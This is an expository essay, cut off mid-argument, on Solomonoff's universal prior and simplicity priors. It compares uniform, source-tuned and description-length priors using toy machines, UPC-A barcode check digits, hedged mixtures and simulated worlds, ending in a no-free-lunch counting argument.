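# Simplicity priors and what counts as a reasonable prior for real-world sensory data

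## Priors, description length and the universal prior

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before seeing any data. The rules of probability determine how these probabilities change with evidence but not where they start, so anyone who learns by those rules needs a prior. Statisticians usually fit the prior to what they know about the process that produces the data. In 1960 Ray Solomonoff proposed that a single prior could serve for data of every kind. It assigns higher probability to data that a short computer program can produce, and is now called the Solomonoff prior, algorithmic probability or the universal prior. Whether it is a reasonable prior for the data that actually reach an agent, such as a scanned barcode, the frames of a simulated world or the picture from a street camera, is a question in the theory of induction, the part of epistemology that deals with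 how past observations bear on future ones.

A very small version of the question needs only two strings of twenty bits:

- A: 01010101010101010101
- B: 01101000111010110010

In *The One True Razor*, an essay on attempts to make Occam's razor precise, Tim Tyler argues that the prior probabilities of strings A and B depend on how the strings arose, "not simply on the properties of the strings themselves". If a fair coin produced them, they are equally probable. If the source is a circuit whose output flips at every tick, A has a good chance of appearing, while B is impossible. If somebody transmits the same access code every morning, and that code is B, then B is almost certain.

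Solomonoff gave the opposite answer. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) quotes the introduction to his 1960 report, which assigns probability $2^{-n}$ to a sequence whose shortest binary description, under a stipulated method of description, has $n$ digits. String A has a brief description, "01 ten times", while string B seems to have none much shorter than itself, so A is more probable. The two answers are less opposed than they look, because Tyler has in mind strings with some definite origin, while Solomonoff wanted a starting point for someone who has no idea of the origin.

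### Bayes' rule and the cost of a prediction

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses a coin about which an agent knows only that it lands heads either one time in three or two times in three. With no reason to prefer one hypothesis, the agent gives each a weight of 1/2. Bayes' rule then says how the weights move: multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, and rescale so that the weights again add up to one. In symbols, for a hypothesis $h$ with prior weight $w(h)$ and data $x$,

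$$w(h\mid x)=\frac{w(h)\,h(x)}{\sum_{h'}w(h')\,h'(x)}.$$

Suppose the coin lands heads. Heads had probability 2/3 under the heads-favouring hypothesis and 1/3 under its rival, so their weights move from 1/2 each to 2/3 and 1/3. For the next flip, the agent averages the two hypotheses' predictions using the new weights and gives heads probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac59$.

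Log loss scores such predictions by taking minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and zero for 1. If the second flip is also heads, our agent's loss is 1 bit on the first flip and 0.85 bits on the second, or 1.85 bits in total. Somebody who knew from the start that the coin favoured heads would have lost 1.17 bits, so the agent's ignorance has added 0.68 bits. It can never add more than one bit, however long the sequence of flips, because the agent's probability for a sequence is always at least half the sequence's probability under the heads-favouring hypothesis.

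Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that the total log loss from predicting a string bit by bit equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the prior gave to the whole string. This total is also roughly a code length, because each probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives shorter code words to more probable strings. If a string's total log loss is 20 bits, its code word in the matching code is about 20 bits long.

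### Three priors on the same strings

The uniform prior gives every string of $n$ bits the probability $2^{-n}$. It charges 20 bits for A, 20 for B, and 20 for a run of twenty ones. It looks like the modest choice, and it makes learning impossible. The probability that the next bit is a 1, after any history $x$ of $n$ bits, is

$$\frac{2^{-(n+1)}}{2^{-n}}=\frac12 ,$$

and the history has dropped out of the calculation. After a million ones, an agent with this prior still gives the next bit even odds, and it goes on paying one bit per bit for as long as the data last.

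The reason is that the uniform prior over strings assigns the same probabilities as full certainty that the source is a fair coin with independent flips. It gives no weight to any rival hypothesis, so no evidence can make one more probable. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate this with a thousand draws from an urn of black and white balls. An agent that treats every sequence of draws as equally likely in effect assigns very high probability to a near-even split, since only one sequence contains no black ball while about $10^{300}$ sequences contain exactly 500. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a forum post written in collaboration with the organisation Iliad, connects the point to the sceptical worries of Sextus Empiricus and Hume, arguing that if our history were a uniform draw from all possible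 histories, the past would not help us predict the future.

A source-tuned prior uses knowledge of the process that generates the data. For a coin of unknown bias, Bayes and Laplace spread the prior evenly over the possible biases rather than over strings. This gives Laplace's rule: after $n$ flips with $n_1$ heads, the next flip is heads with probability $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. After twenty heads in a row, the probability of another is 21/22, and the whole run takes 4.4 bits to encode, compared with 20 under the uniform prior over strings.

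The same prior does badly on string A. It depends only on the number of ones, which is ten in both A and B, so its log loss is 21.9 bits on each, slightly more than the uniform prior's. Tuning a prior to knowledge about the source reduces the loss when that knowledge is right. An agent who knew that the source alternates, and was unsure only about the first bit, would have a log loss of one bit on A. The same agent would have infinite log loss on B, because it gave B probability zero.

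A prior based on description length is meant to capture both the pattern in A and the pattern in the run of ones without either being specified in advance. This requires an exact definition of a description.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The standard account takes descriptions to be computer programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine is one that can imitate any other when it receives a suitable program. Fix one such machine, call it $U$, and measure all program lengths on it: this is the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length $\ell(p)$, in bits, of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print $x$:

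$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p):U(p)=x\}.$$

A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. For a typical string of a million coin flips, no program is appreciably shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it. The choice of $U$ changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$, though that constant can matter a good deal when the complexities being compared are small.

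The definition also applies to computable priors. A prior $m$ is computable if some program calculates $m(x)$ to any desired accuracy and halts, and $K(m)$ is the length of the shortest such program. The fair-coin prior has a tiny $K(m)$, while a prior that encodes everything an engineer knows about some device might have a $K(m)$ of many thousands of bits.

Hutter restricts the programs to ones that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The quantities $2^{-K(x)}$ then sum to at most one over all $x$ (Kraft's inequality), so an agent can use them as prior weights.

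### The universal prior

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences by the lengths of the inputs that a universal Turing machine needs in order to produce them. He offered several versions of the idea and, by his own account, few rigorous results. The clean form in use today goes back to Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician whose name the complexity measure carries, although Solomonoff had arrived at the measure before him. Hutter writes it as

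$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)} .$$

Here $U(p)=x*$ means that the output of $p$ begins with $x$. The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would not produce $x$ without their last bit, so that extensions of a program are not counted separately.

Suppose the reference machine runs on an endless series of fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips begin with one particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$, so $M(x)$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$. Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same weights by counting. They treat all programs of some great length $L$ as equally likely. A core program of $n$ bits can be padded to length $L$ in $2^{L-n}$ ways, all of which do the same thing, so its share of the total is $2^{L-n}/2^{L}=2^{-n}$. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. Indifference over programs therefore gives an agent a strong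 preference for simple patterns without anyone adding it by hand, whereas the agent that was indifferent over strings could not learn.

A toy machine shows the arithmetic. Let it understand three kinds of program:

- 0 followed by any bits: copy those bits to the output.
- 10 followed by one bit: print that bit for ever.
- 11 followed by two bits: print that pair for ever.

Three programs on this machine output a string of twenty ones. The single-bit loop is 3 bits long and has weight 1/8, the pair loop is 4 bits long and has weight 1/16, and the copying program is 21 bits long and has weight $2^{-21}$. Their total weight is a little over 3/16, for a log loss of 2.4 bits. String A has a pair loop and a copying program, with a total weight just over 1/16 and a log loss of 4 bits. String B has only its copying program, so its log loss is 21 bits. Under this prior, A is 131,073 times as probable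 as B.

| Total log loss in bits | Twenty ones | String A | String B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over strings | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tuned to a coin of unknown bias | 4.4 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Description length on the toy machine | 2.4 | 4.0 | 21.0 |

To predict the next bit, the agent divides the weight of the programs that fit the longer string by the weight of those that fit the string so far, $M(x1)/M(x)$. This is Bayes' rule with programs as the hypotheses. As the agent sees more ones, the probability it gives to a further 1 rises from 1/2 to 5/8, 4/5, 7/8 and 13/14. After twenty ones, it gives a zero a probability of about 1 in 786,000. The probability of a further 1 rises because each new bit halves the weight of the copying programs that still fit, while the loops keep all of theirs.

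The toy machine can represent only two patterns and would treat anything else as noise. A universal machine runs every possible program, so its sum has infinitely many terms, but the shortest program still nearly determines the total. Gács and Vitányi show that $-\log_2 M(x)$ is at most the length of the shortest program for $x$, and is smaller by no more than about twice the logarithm of that length.

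Hutter reports that $M$ agrees, up to a constant factor, with a weighted average of all the probability distributions $\nu$ that a program can at least approximate from below, where each $\nu$ has weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. (He calls the weights the "universal prior"; here, as in much of the literature, the term means $M$.) This agreement explains why a sum over deterministic programs can handle random sources. Rathmanner and Hutter's intuition is that any random source is a mixture of deterministic ones. For example, someone who is 60 per cent sure that the cat is behind the left door is dividing their belief among definite possibilities.

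Some programs print part of a string and then run forever without printing more, so $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ can add up to less than $M(x)$. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. Solomonoff preferred to rescale the two continuations so that their probabilities given $x$ add up to 1. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2008) still favored the rescaled version, arguing that its predictions can converge much faster.

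### Dominance

The most important property of $M$ is that it never falls far behind any computable prior on any string. The argument takes a few lines. Let $m$ be a computable prior. A fixed and fairly short routine can take a program for $m$, together with a supply of fair coin flips, and turn the flips into an output that begins with $x$ with probability exactly $m(x)$. (It reads the flips as the binary digits of a random point between 0 and 1, cuts that interval into pieces in proportion to $m$, and prints the string whose piece contains the point.) Now go back to the reference machine with random input. The chance that the opening flips happen to spell out the shortest program for $m$ is $2^{-K(m)}$. When they do, the output begins with $x$ with probability $m(x)$. Other inputs can only add to the total. So, up to a constant factor for the fixed routine,

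$$M(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(m)}\,m(x)\qquad\text{for every string }x .$$

Take minus the logarithm of both sides and the inequality becomes a statement about cost:

$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 m(x)+K(m)+c .$$

The total log loss of $M$ exceeds that of $m$ by at most about $K(m)$ bits. The reasoning is the same as in the coin example, where an agent that gave the true hypothesis half its belief could lose at most one extra bit. Here the agent gives the true hypothesis $2^{-K(m)}$ of its belief, so it can lose at most $K(m)$ extra bits.

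The bound holds for each string separately, with no assumption about where the string came from, and it does not grow with the length of the data. For illustration, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 3/4, and $K(m)$ and the constant total 100 bits. Encoding ten thousand flips takes 8,113 bits on average with the prior tuned to this coin, 10,000 with the uniform prior, and at most 8,213 with the universal prior. For a million flips, the figures are about 811,300, 1,000,000 and 811,400. The uniform prior's excess over the tuned prior has grown a hundredfold, while the universal prior's is still at most 100 bits.

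When $m$ is the source-tuned prior, $K(m)$ is an upper limit on the extra bits $M$ needs because the source is unknown. The bound does not limit $M$'s advantage on strings to which $m$ assigns low probability. There, $M$ may need fewer bits than $m$ by any amount, as in the example of the alternating prior and string B.

Hutter argues that no simple rule for assigning weights can improve on the weights $2^{-K(m)}$ by more than a constant. If a short program computes the weights $w'(m)$, then that program and a code based on the weights together describe $m$ in about $-\log_2 w'(m)$ bits, so $K(m)$ cannot be much larger than that. A rule can give a few chosen hypotheses substantially more weight only if the rule is long.

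Hutter also fits tuned priors into this scheme. An agent can start with a prior that assumes nothing about the source, update it on everything it has experienced, and use the result as its prior for the next problem. The agent then gets from earlier data the knowledge that an engineer would build into a source-tuned prior.

### Convergence

Dominance compares total costs. If one adds the assumption that the data really do come from a computable distribution $m$, it also shows that the predictions themselves become accurate. Solomonoff published this theorem in 1978. In his later statement of it, for binary data and the rescaled version of $M$, the bound is approximately

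$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_m\!\left[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-m(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right]\;\lesssim\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(m),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before the $t$-th and $\mathbb{E}_m$ for the average over data drawn from $m$. In words: at each step, take the difference between the probability that $M$ gives to a 1 and the true probability, square it, and add up the squares over an endless stream. The expected total is finite, and it is proportional to the complexity of the source. Hutter's version covers any finite alphabet, measures the error by a related distance, and has $K(m)\ln 2$ on the right.

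The proof uses the fact that the squared error at each step is at most half the expected extra log loss, measured in nats. These extra losses add up to the expected difference between the total losses of $M$ and $m$. Dominance caps that difference at $K(m)$ bits, or $K(m)\ln 2$ nats.

With the assumed figure of 100 bits, the squared errors add up to no more than about 35. On average, the universal prior can therefore be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 bits, however long the stream is. The actual number may be far smaller.

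Gács and Vitányi illustrate the theorem with a stream whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of $\pi$ and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The probability that $M$ assigns to the correct next bit tends to one half at odd positions and to 1 at even positions. Nobody has to tell the agent that the stream has two parts or that one of them contains the digits of $\pi$.

The bound limits the total prediction error but doesn't guarantee a good prediction of the next bit. Hutter shows that after an unbroken run of $n$ ones, $M$ gives a zero a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$. This probability falls quickly for most $n$ but jumps back up whenever $n$ has a short description. An agent with this prior would therefore think the sun more likely to fail on day $2^{20}$ than on a nearby day whose number has no short description. Hutter grants that this looks odd, but adds that things do sometimes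 happen at round numbers, such as the software trouble that people expected on 1 January 2000. Such spikes are rare because the total error is finite.

### Why no program can compute it

According to Vitányi's summary of Solomonoff's result in *A General System for Machine Learning*, a single distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. His one caveat is that this distribution is incomputable.

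Sterkenburg gives a short proof adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Suppose that a program could compute the predictions of $M$. Then another program could build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit with a predicted probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because this program generates it, so by the convergence theorem the predictions must approach certainty in the correct next bit. But the correct bit's predicted probability is never more than one half, so no program can compute the predictions. The same argument applies to any method that learns every computable sequence.

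An algorithm can approximate $M(x)$ by running all possible programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ each time it finds another minimal program that prints $x$. The total rises towards $M(x)$ and never exceeds it. But the algorithm can't determine how close the total is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print $x$ on the next. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such values. The estimated ratio can rise or fall as the totals increase, so a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

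## Barcodes, a source whose rules are known

Tyler claims in *The One True Razor* that a string's probability depends on what produced it. This is easiest to examine with a source whose rules are public, such as barcodes. The barcode on a packet in an American supermarket usually encodes a 12-digit number, in a format called UPC-A. The system dates from 1973. GS1 (2025), the standards organisation that now runs it, sets out the rules in a specification whose draft of release 26 is 607 pages long, but very little of it is necessary here.

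### How the twelve digits fit together

The number starts with a company prefix, which GS1's national branches license to a business. An item reference comes next, which the business picks for each product, and the last digit is a check on the rest. According to *UPC (GTIN-12)*, a guide from the barcode supplier Barcode Graphics, the prefix has six to ten digits, and the prefix and item reference together always have eleven. A company with a six-digit prefix can therefore number 100,000 products, and one with a ten-digit prefix can number ten.

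To find the check digit, multiply the eleven digits by 3 and 1 in turn, starting with 3 on the left, and add up the results. The check digit is whatever brings the total to a multiple of ten. Softmatic's *Barcode UPC-A Explained*, from a maker of barcode software, works through the number 03600029145:

$$0\cdot3+3\cdot1+6\cdot3+0\cdot1+0\cdot3+0\cdot1+2\cdot3+9\cdot1+1\cdot3+4\cdot1+5\cdot3=58 .$$

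The next multiple of ten is 60, so the check digit is 2 and the full code is 036000291452.

According to GS1, the rule is meant to catch badly formed numbers, such as those mistyped by hand. It catches every mistake in a single digit, because a digit that is off by $d$ shifts the weighted total by $d$ or $3d$, and neither is a multiple of ten for any $d$ from 1 to 9. Swapping two neighbouring digits $a$ and $b$ shifts the total by $2(a-b)$, so the rule also catches swaps unless the digits differ by five.

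### The same code under different priors

An agent who knows only that each code has twelve decimal digits, and gives all $10^{12}$ strings equal probability, has a log loss of $12\log_2 10 = 39.86$ bits per code. If the agent also knows the check rule, only $10^{11}$ strings remain possible and the loss falls to 36.54 bits. The difference of 3.32 bits is the log loss on one decimal digit, because the other eleven digits determine the last.

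Further facts about the numbering system help only a little. GS1's table of prefixes lists those that begin with 5 as reserved for future use, and ruling them out would save another 0.15 bits. Knowing what the shop stocks helps much more. If it sells 30,000 products equally often, an agent with the stock list has a loss of $\log_2 30{,}000 = 14.87$ bits per scan.

An agent who knows the check rule and nothing else about the numbers considers the barcodes 000000000000 and 036000291452 equally probable, because both pass the check (the weighted total of the zeros is 0). If the shop stocks the item numbered 036000291452, the agent with the stock list gives that code a probability of 1 in 30,000. The string of zeros can't be an ordinary product's barcode, because GS1 reserves the prefix 000000 for numbers that a company uses internally.

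The universal prior favours the zeros, and the toy machine of the previous section gives a rough idea of how much. Writing each decimal digit as four bits turns both codes into strings of 48 bits. Two short loops can print the 48 zero bits, for a log loss of 2.4 bits. The only program for the other code is the one that copies it, for a log loss of 49 bits. On this machine the zeros are therefore about $10^{14}$ times as probable.

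| Log loss in bits on a single code | 000000000000 | 036000291452 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over twelve digits | 39.86 | 39.86 |
| Check rule only | 36.54 | 36.54 |
| Stock list of 30,000 products | infinite | 14.87 |
| Description length on the toy machine | 2.4 | 49.0 |

A full universal machine would give different figures and probably a smaller gap. But the prior will favor the zeros on any reference machine where repeating a digit takes a much shorter program than spelling out twelve arbitrary ones.

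Length raises the same difficulty. Product numbers in the GS1 system have 8, 12, 13 or 14 digits. A prior that weights complete messages by their shortest descriptions makes the one-digit message "7" far more probable than a typical twelve-digit code, but the one-digit message never occurs at a till.

So Tyler is right about the single scan. For an agent behind a till, the stock list gives a sensible ranking and the universal prior gives a poor one. The universal prior's ranking seems more reasonable for an agent attached to an unlabelled wire, where a run of zeros might come from an idle line or an empty field. It is harder to say how much the poor ranking harms the predictions of an agent that goes on to see many more codes.

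### How long it takes to learn the check rule

Suppose the check rule takes 400 bits to state. This is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since a single line of fifty characters, at eight bits each, can compute the digit. Suppose also that an agent has two hypotheses. The first is that the codes obey the check rule, and it has a prior weight of $2^{-400}$. The second is that all twelve digits are free, and it has the remaining weight. This is a simplified universal prior that keeps only the two programs that matter here.

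Each valid code is ten times as probable under the check rule as under free digits, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by ten. The agent gives the rule a probability of 4 per cent after 119 codes, 28 per cent after 120, 79 per cent after 121 and 97 per cent after 122. It therefore seems to learn nothing for over a hundred scans before learning the rule within three or four.

The total losses show the same crossing. After $n$ codes, the uniform prior has lost $39.86n$ bits. By dominance, the learner has lost at most $36.54n+400$ bits, which is 400 more than an agent who knew the rule from the start. The two lines meet at $n=400/3.32\approx120.4$, so the learner is ahead of the uniform prior from the 121st code on.

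The full universal prior contains many more than two hypotheses. Some may partly predict the last digit sooner, for instance by predicting whether it is odd or even. An agent using this prior must also learn things that the two-hypothesis agent took for granted, such as that the digits come in groups of twelve. Learning these adds to the 400 bits, but it does not add bits to every scan.

### Why the stock list takes longer

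The stock list saves far more per scan than the check rule, but it is far longer. Companies can assign item references arbitrarily, according to GTIN.info, a guide to product numbers, so no short program generates a typical list. There are about $2^{693{,}000}$ ways to choose 30,000 codes from the $10^{11}$ valid ones, so a typical list takes about 693,000 bits to describe, compared with 400 for the rule.

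Company prefixes make a shorter description possible. If the 30,000 products come from 1,000 companies with six-digit prefixes, the description can state each prefix once and then list the item references, which reduces the total to about 406,000 bits. It would be shorter still if a company numbered its products consecutively. The remaining information can't be worked out from the rules, so the agent has to see each product, or be told of it, before it can predict that product well.

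Suppose an agent knows the check rule and knows that the shop has 30,000 equally popular products, but not which ones, and treats every possible list as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a product the agent has already seen takes 14.87 bits to encode, the same as for someone with the list. A product it has not seen takes 36.54 bits at the start, 37.54 once the agent has seen half the products, and 51.4 if it is the only one left unseen.

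This learning is gradual, unlike the sudden jump at the 121st code. The first repeated product appears after about 220 scans on average, and from then on the agent is ahead of one who knows only the check rule. After 30,000 scans it has met about 63 per cent of the range. It needs about 327,000 scans on average to meet the whole range, and only then has it learned all 693,000 bits.

Dominance still holds, since the excess over the stock-list prior stops growing once the last product has appeared. But the limit is 693,000 bits, which is too large to guarantee a shop good predictions in its first week. The universal prior's guarantee is strong for sources with short rules and weak for sources that consist mostly of arbitrary facts. Barcodes have both short rules and many arbitrary facts, so the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on which of these the tuned prior contains.

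### Giving the universal prior what the engineer knows

Defenders of the universal prior have a reply to this. The comparison was unfair, because the engineer who built the tuned prior had read the specification and the stock file, while the universal prior started with nothing. Give both the same information. Hutter's suggestion, that an agent should carry its posterior from past experience into the next problem, amounts to putting the background knowledge in front of the barcodes as earlier data. If $y$ is the background material and $x$ the run of barcodes, the agent predicts with

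$$M(x\mid y)=\frac{M(yx)}{M(y)} .$$

For a tuned prior $m$, access to $y$ changes the limit on the excess loss from about $K(m)$ to about $K(m\mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that computes $m$ when it can read $y$. The new limit leaves out terms that grow only with the logarithm of the length of $y$.

Suppose that $y$ states the check rule in usable form and that pointing to it takes 40 bits, again a stipulated figure. The learner then overtakes the uniform prior after 13 codes instead of 121. The saving is much larger for the stock list. If $y$ includes the shop's file, the program no longer has to contain 693,000 bits of product numbers and only has to specify that the coming codes are drawn at random from that file. The engineer gets the list from the same file, so neither agent has an advantage.

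The specification may not give the agent the rule in usable form, because it is written in English, and an agent that has seen only those 607 pages may not be able to extract the rule from them. A human engineer has years of experience with language and expects documents to describe what they claim to describe. To give the universal prior the same advantage, $y$ would have to include much of that experience too, perhaps as a library containing both descriptions of things and records of the things themselves. Old scans are a simpler kind of background, and with a few hundred of them in $y$, the agent starts its new job with the check rule already learned.

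The reply succeeds, I think most people on either side would grant, as a matter of arithmetic.

A supporter of tuned priors can still answer that the universal prior adds little once the agent has read the stock file. The agent's predictions are then nearly the same as the engineer's, and the engineer's predictor runs on a cheap chip, while nobody can compute the universal prior exactly. That seems right for an ordinary day at the till. The two sets of predictions diverge when the file or the specification turns out to be wrong.

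### The first misprint

A prior that contains only valid barcodes gives every invalid code probability zero. Invalid codes can still reach the agent, even though a barcode reader verifies the check digit automatically, as GS1's *AIDC validation rules* explain. Suppose a label carries the number 036000291453. The weighted total is 61, so the reader rejects it, and the cashier types in the digits as they stand. The agent then receives a code to which it gave probability zero, so its log loss is infinite, and good predictions on other days can't offset it.

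The agent also cannot continue, because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability that the hypotheses gave to the data. Here that total is zero, so there is no posterior and no next prediction. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Wei Dai objects that an agent with a universal prior could never realise that the prior was wrong. The barcode-only agent is open to the same objection, as a single misprint shows.

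The source can also depart from the model without anybody making a mistake. GS1 reserves codes that begin with 2 for restricted use within a region, including for goods sold by weight. An engineer who allowed only ordinary company prefixes would have ruled out the code on a bag of weighed apples. GS1 may one day open the range that begins with 5. It also supports an industry goal of having tills around the world read two-dimensional barcodes by the end of 2027. These can carry more data along with the product number, so a prior over twelve-digit strings alone would not cover them.

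An engineer can patch the model by assuming that one code in 10,000 is invalid and that all invalid codes are equally likely. A valid code then takes an extra 0.00014 bits to encode, and a misprint takes 53 bits instead of infinitely many. The patch is worth having, but it covers only the failure that the engineer thought of, so the first 13-digit code still causes an infinite loss.

### Hedging with one per cent

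A more general patch is to keep the barcode model $m$ and reserve a little belief for the universal prior:

$$h(x)=0.99\,m(x)+0.01\,M(x).$$

Since $h(x)$ is at least $0.99\,m(x)$, the hedged agent's total loss exceeds that of the barcode model by at most $-\log_2 0.99=0.0145$ bits. Since $h(x)$ is also at least $0.01\,M(x)$, its loss exceeds that of the universal prior by at most $\log_2 100=6.64$ bits. Both limits apply to the entire stream, however many codes it contains. Hedging therefore adds very little loss if the barcode model is right, and limits the loss from using the model if it is wrong.

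Suppose that one of 10,000 codes is a misprint, and that the patched model, with its misprint rate of one in 10,000, takes 500 bits to state, including the constant in the dominance bound.

| Prior | Total log loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Valid barcodes only | infinite |
| Uniform over twelve digits | 398,631 |
| Patched barcode model | 365,430 |
| Universal prior | at most 365,930 |
| Hedge, 99% valid barcodes and 1% universal | at most 365,937 |

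The hedged agent may lose several hundred bits on the misprinted code. While the codes are valid, the universal prior falls behind the barcode model by the few hundred bits it loses while learning the rule, so its share of the agent's belief drops far below one per cent. The misprint then rules out the barcode model, leaving only the universal prior. The agent's total loss stays within the limit because it had avoided losing those bits earlier. From then on, the agent predicts exactly as the universal prior would after the same history, so it still expects valid check digits but no longer treats an error as impossible.

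The exact division of belief matters fairly little. At 90 and 10 per cent, the limits are 0.15 and 3.32 bits. If the universal prior gets only one part in a million, the agent can lose at most 20 bits relative to it, which is less than a single code takes under the check rule. The hedge also keeps the dominance property, because if $M$ never trails a computable prior by more than $k$ bits, $h$ never trails that prior by more than $k + 6.64$ bits.

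A working till cannot run $M$, so it would have to give the one per cent to a general-purpose learner that a computer can run. The limit of 6.64 bits would then hold relative to that learner, and the protection would depend on how well the learner predicts whatever arrives in place of a valid barcode.

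## Simulated worlds with arbitrary rules

The general-purpose learner in that hedge has to cope with whatever it encounters after the barcode model fails, and in a simulated world the programmer can make that almost anything. In 2010, a commenter on Wei Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* suggested that agents with permanently wired-in priors would do very badly in certain simulated worlds, where Occam's razor need not hold.

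If "wired in" means that evidence cannot change the agent's beliefs, the agent will do badly in ordinary worlds too. A more interesting agent starts from the universal prior and updates by Bayes' rule. Whether a programmer can make this agent do badly depends on what is arbitrary about the world. The programmer might pick a rule for no reason, fill the world with random facts, choose its whole history at random, or build it to contradict the agent's predictions.

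### Odd rules that are short

Suppose the world is a row of black and white cells that all update together at each tick of a clock. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, so a table with eight entries specifies the world's entire law of nature, and there are $2^8=256$ possible laws. Mathematicians call these worlds elementary cellular automata. The programmer starts with a single black cell, fills in the table by flipping a coin eight times, and lets the agent watch.

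This law has no justification and may resemble nothing in the agent's experience, but eight bits are enough to specify it. Suppose the rest of the program, which can run such a world with any table, takes 500 bits. Somebody who knew the law would have no log loss, so by dominance an agent with the universal prior has a total log loss of at most about 508 bits, however long it watches. The universal prior favours short programs, whether or not they produce worlds like ours.

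In *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, a forum post written as a dialogue, one speaker asks how we know that the universe is not a machine that, with 99 per cent probability, follows each 0 with a huge number of 1s. She argues that the universal prior's probabilities would be wrong in such a universe. They probably would be at first. But she can describe the machine in one sentence, so a program for it should be fairly short, and the agent can lose no more than about the length of that program before its predictions become accurate.

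### A world full of random facts

Now the programmer lays a floor of one million tiles and flips a coin for each tile to decide whether it rings when stepped on. The tiles never change after that. The agent walks over the floor row by row and goes back to the first tile after reaching the last. Suppose it takes 500 bits to state the route and the rule that tiles never change. Listing which tiles ring takes another million bits.

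| Total log loss in bits | After one crossing | After two crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Told the law and the table | 0 | 0 |
| Told the law only | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Uniform over strings | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Universal prior | at most 1,000,500 | at most 1,000,500 |

The universal prior may lose a million bits to a prior that contains the table, as may every other prior that lacks it. Before the first visit to a tile, an agent can do no better on average than to give ringing and silence equal probability, which loses one bit. If it gives one outcome a probability of 90 per cent, it loses 0.15 bits when that outcome occurs and 3.32 bits when it doesn't, for an average of 1.74 bits because the coin was fair. Counting the possible tables gives the same limit, since there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ of them and no agent can give every one a probability above $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

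The shop's stock list was also a long table, but an engineer could copy it from the shopkeeper's files into a tuned prior. Only the programmer has the table of tiles. Unless the programmer shares it, an engineer can't build the agent that beats the universal prior by a million bits, and the best agent they could build beats it by at most 500 bits.

The bound also limits total loss but not how long that loss takes to accumulate. At one new tile a second, the agent hears the whole floor in under twelve days, but at one a day it needs more than 2,700 years and keeps meeting tiles it can't predict throughout. The loss is a million bits in both cases. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) notes that Solomonoff's theory can bound the total number of errors but "gives no indication of when these errors may occur".

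Even a short rule can take an extremely long time to learn. A commenter on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* describes a short program that prints BB(20) zeros and then ones forever. BB(20) is a busy beaver number, which in one version is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with twenty states can take. The table of such a machine has forty entries and takes about 256 bits to write down, so the whole program might take 500. But BB(20) is far more steps than any physical machine could make. An agent with the universal prior would correctly predict zeros for all that time, then lose a few hundred bits when the first 1 arrived. Its total loss would stay within the theoretical bound, but no agent in a physical universe would survive long enough to see the first 1.

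A programmer who wants a million random-looking tiles would probably use a pseudo-random generator, a short program that turns a small starting number called a seed into a long irregular string, rather than flip a coin a million times. Suppose that the law, the generator and a 64-bit seed take 1,100 bits together. An agent with the universal prior then loses at most about 1,100 bits on the whole floor, compared with about a million on the coin-flipped floor, because it has in effect tried every seed. The universal prior does not penalize the computation this requires, although a real machine that tests a billion seeds a second could need 585 years to go through them all.

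### A world drawn from all possible worlds

The third programmer decides every event by coin flip, so all histories of a given length are equally likely. The no-free-lunch theorems, associated mainly with the mathematician David Wolpert, cover this case.

Lattimore and Hutter prove a version of which Wolpert's is a generalisation. Take a finite set of things to classify, such as the tiles, and a finite set $Y$ of labels, such as ringing and silence. A world gives each tile one label. A learning algorithm sees the labels of some tiles and guesses the rest, and its loss is the share of guesses that are wrong. Averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight, this loss is

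$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

for every algorithm, or one half when there are two labels.

For example, three tiles allow eight worlds. If the first two tiles ring, two worlds remain, and the third tile rings in only one of them, so any guess about it is right in one world and wrong in the other. The same holds after any other observation and for any number of tiles, because under equal weighting the labels an agent has seen carry no information about the ones it has not. Preferring simple worlds, or complicated ones, therefore does not improve its guesses on average.

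Counting programs leads to the same place. A string of $n$ bits is compressible by more than $c$ bits if some program shorter than $n-c$ bits prints it. The number of programs that short is at most

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{\,n-c-1}=2^{\,n-c}-1 ,$$

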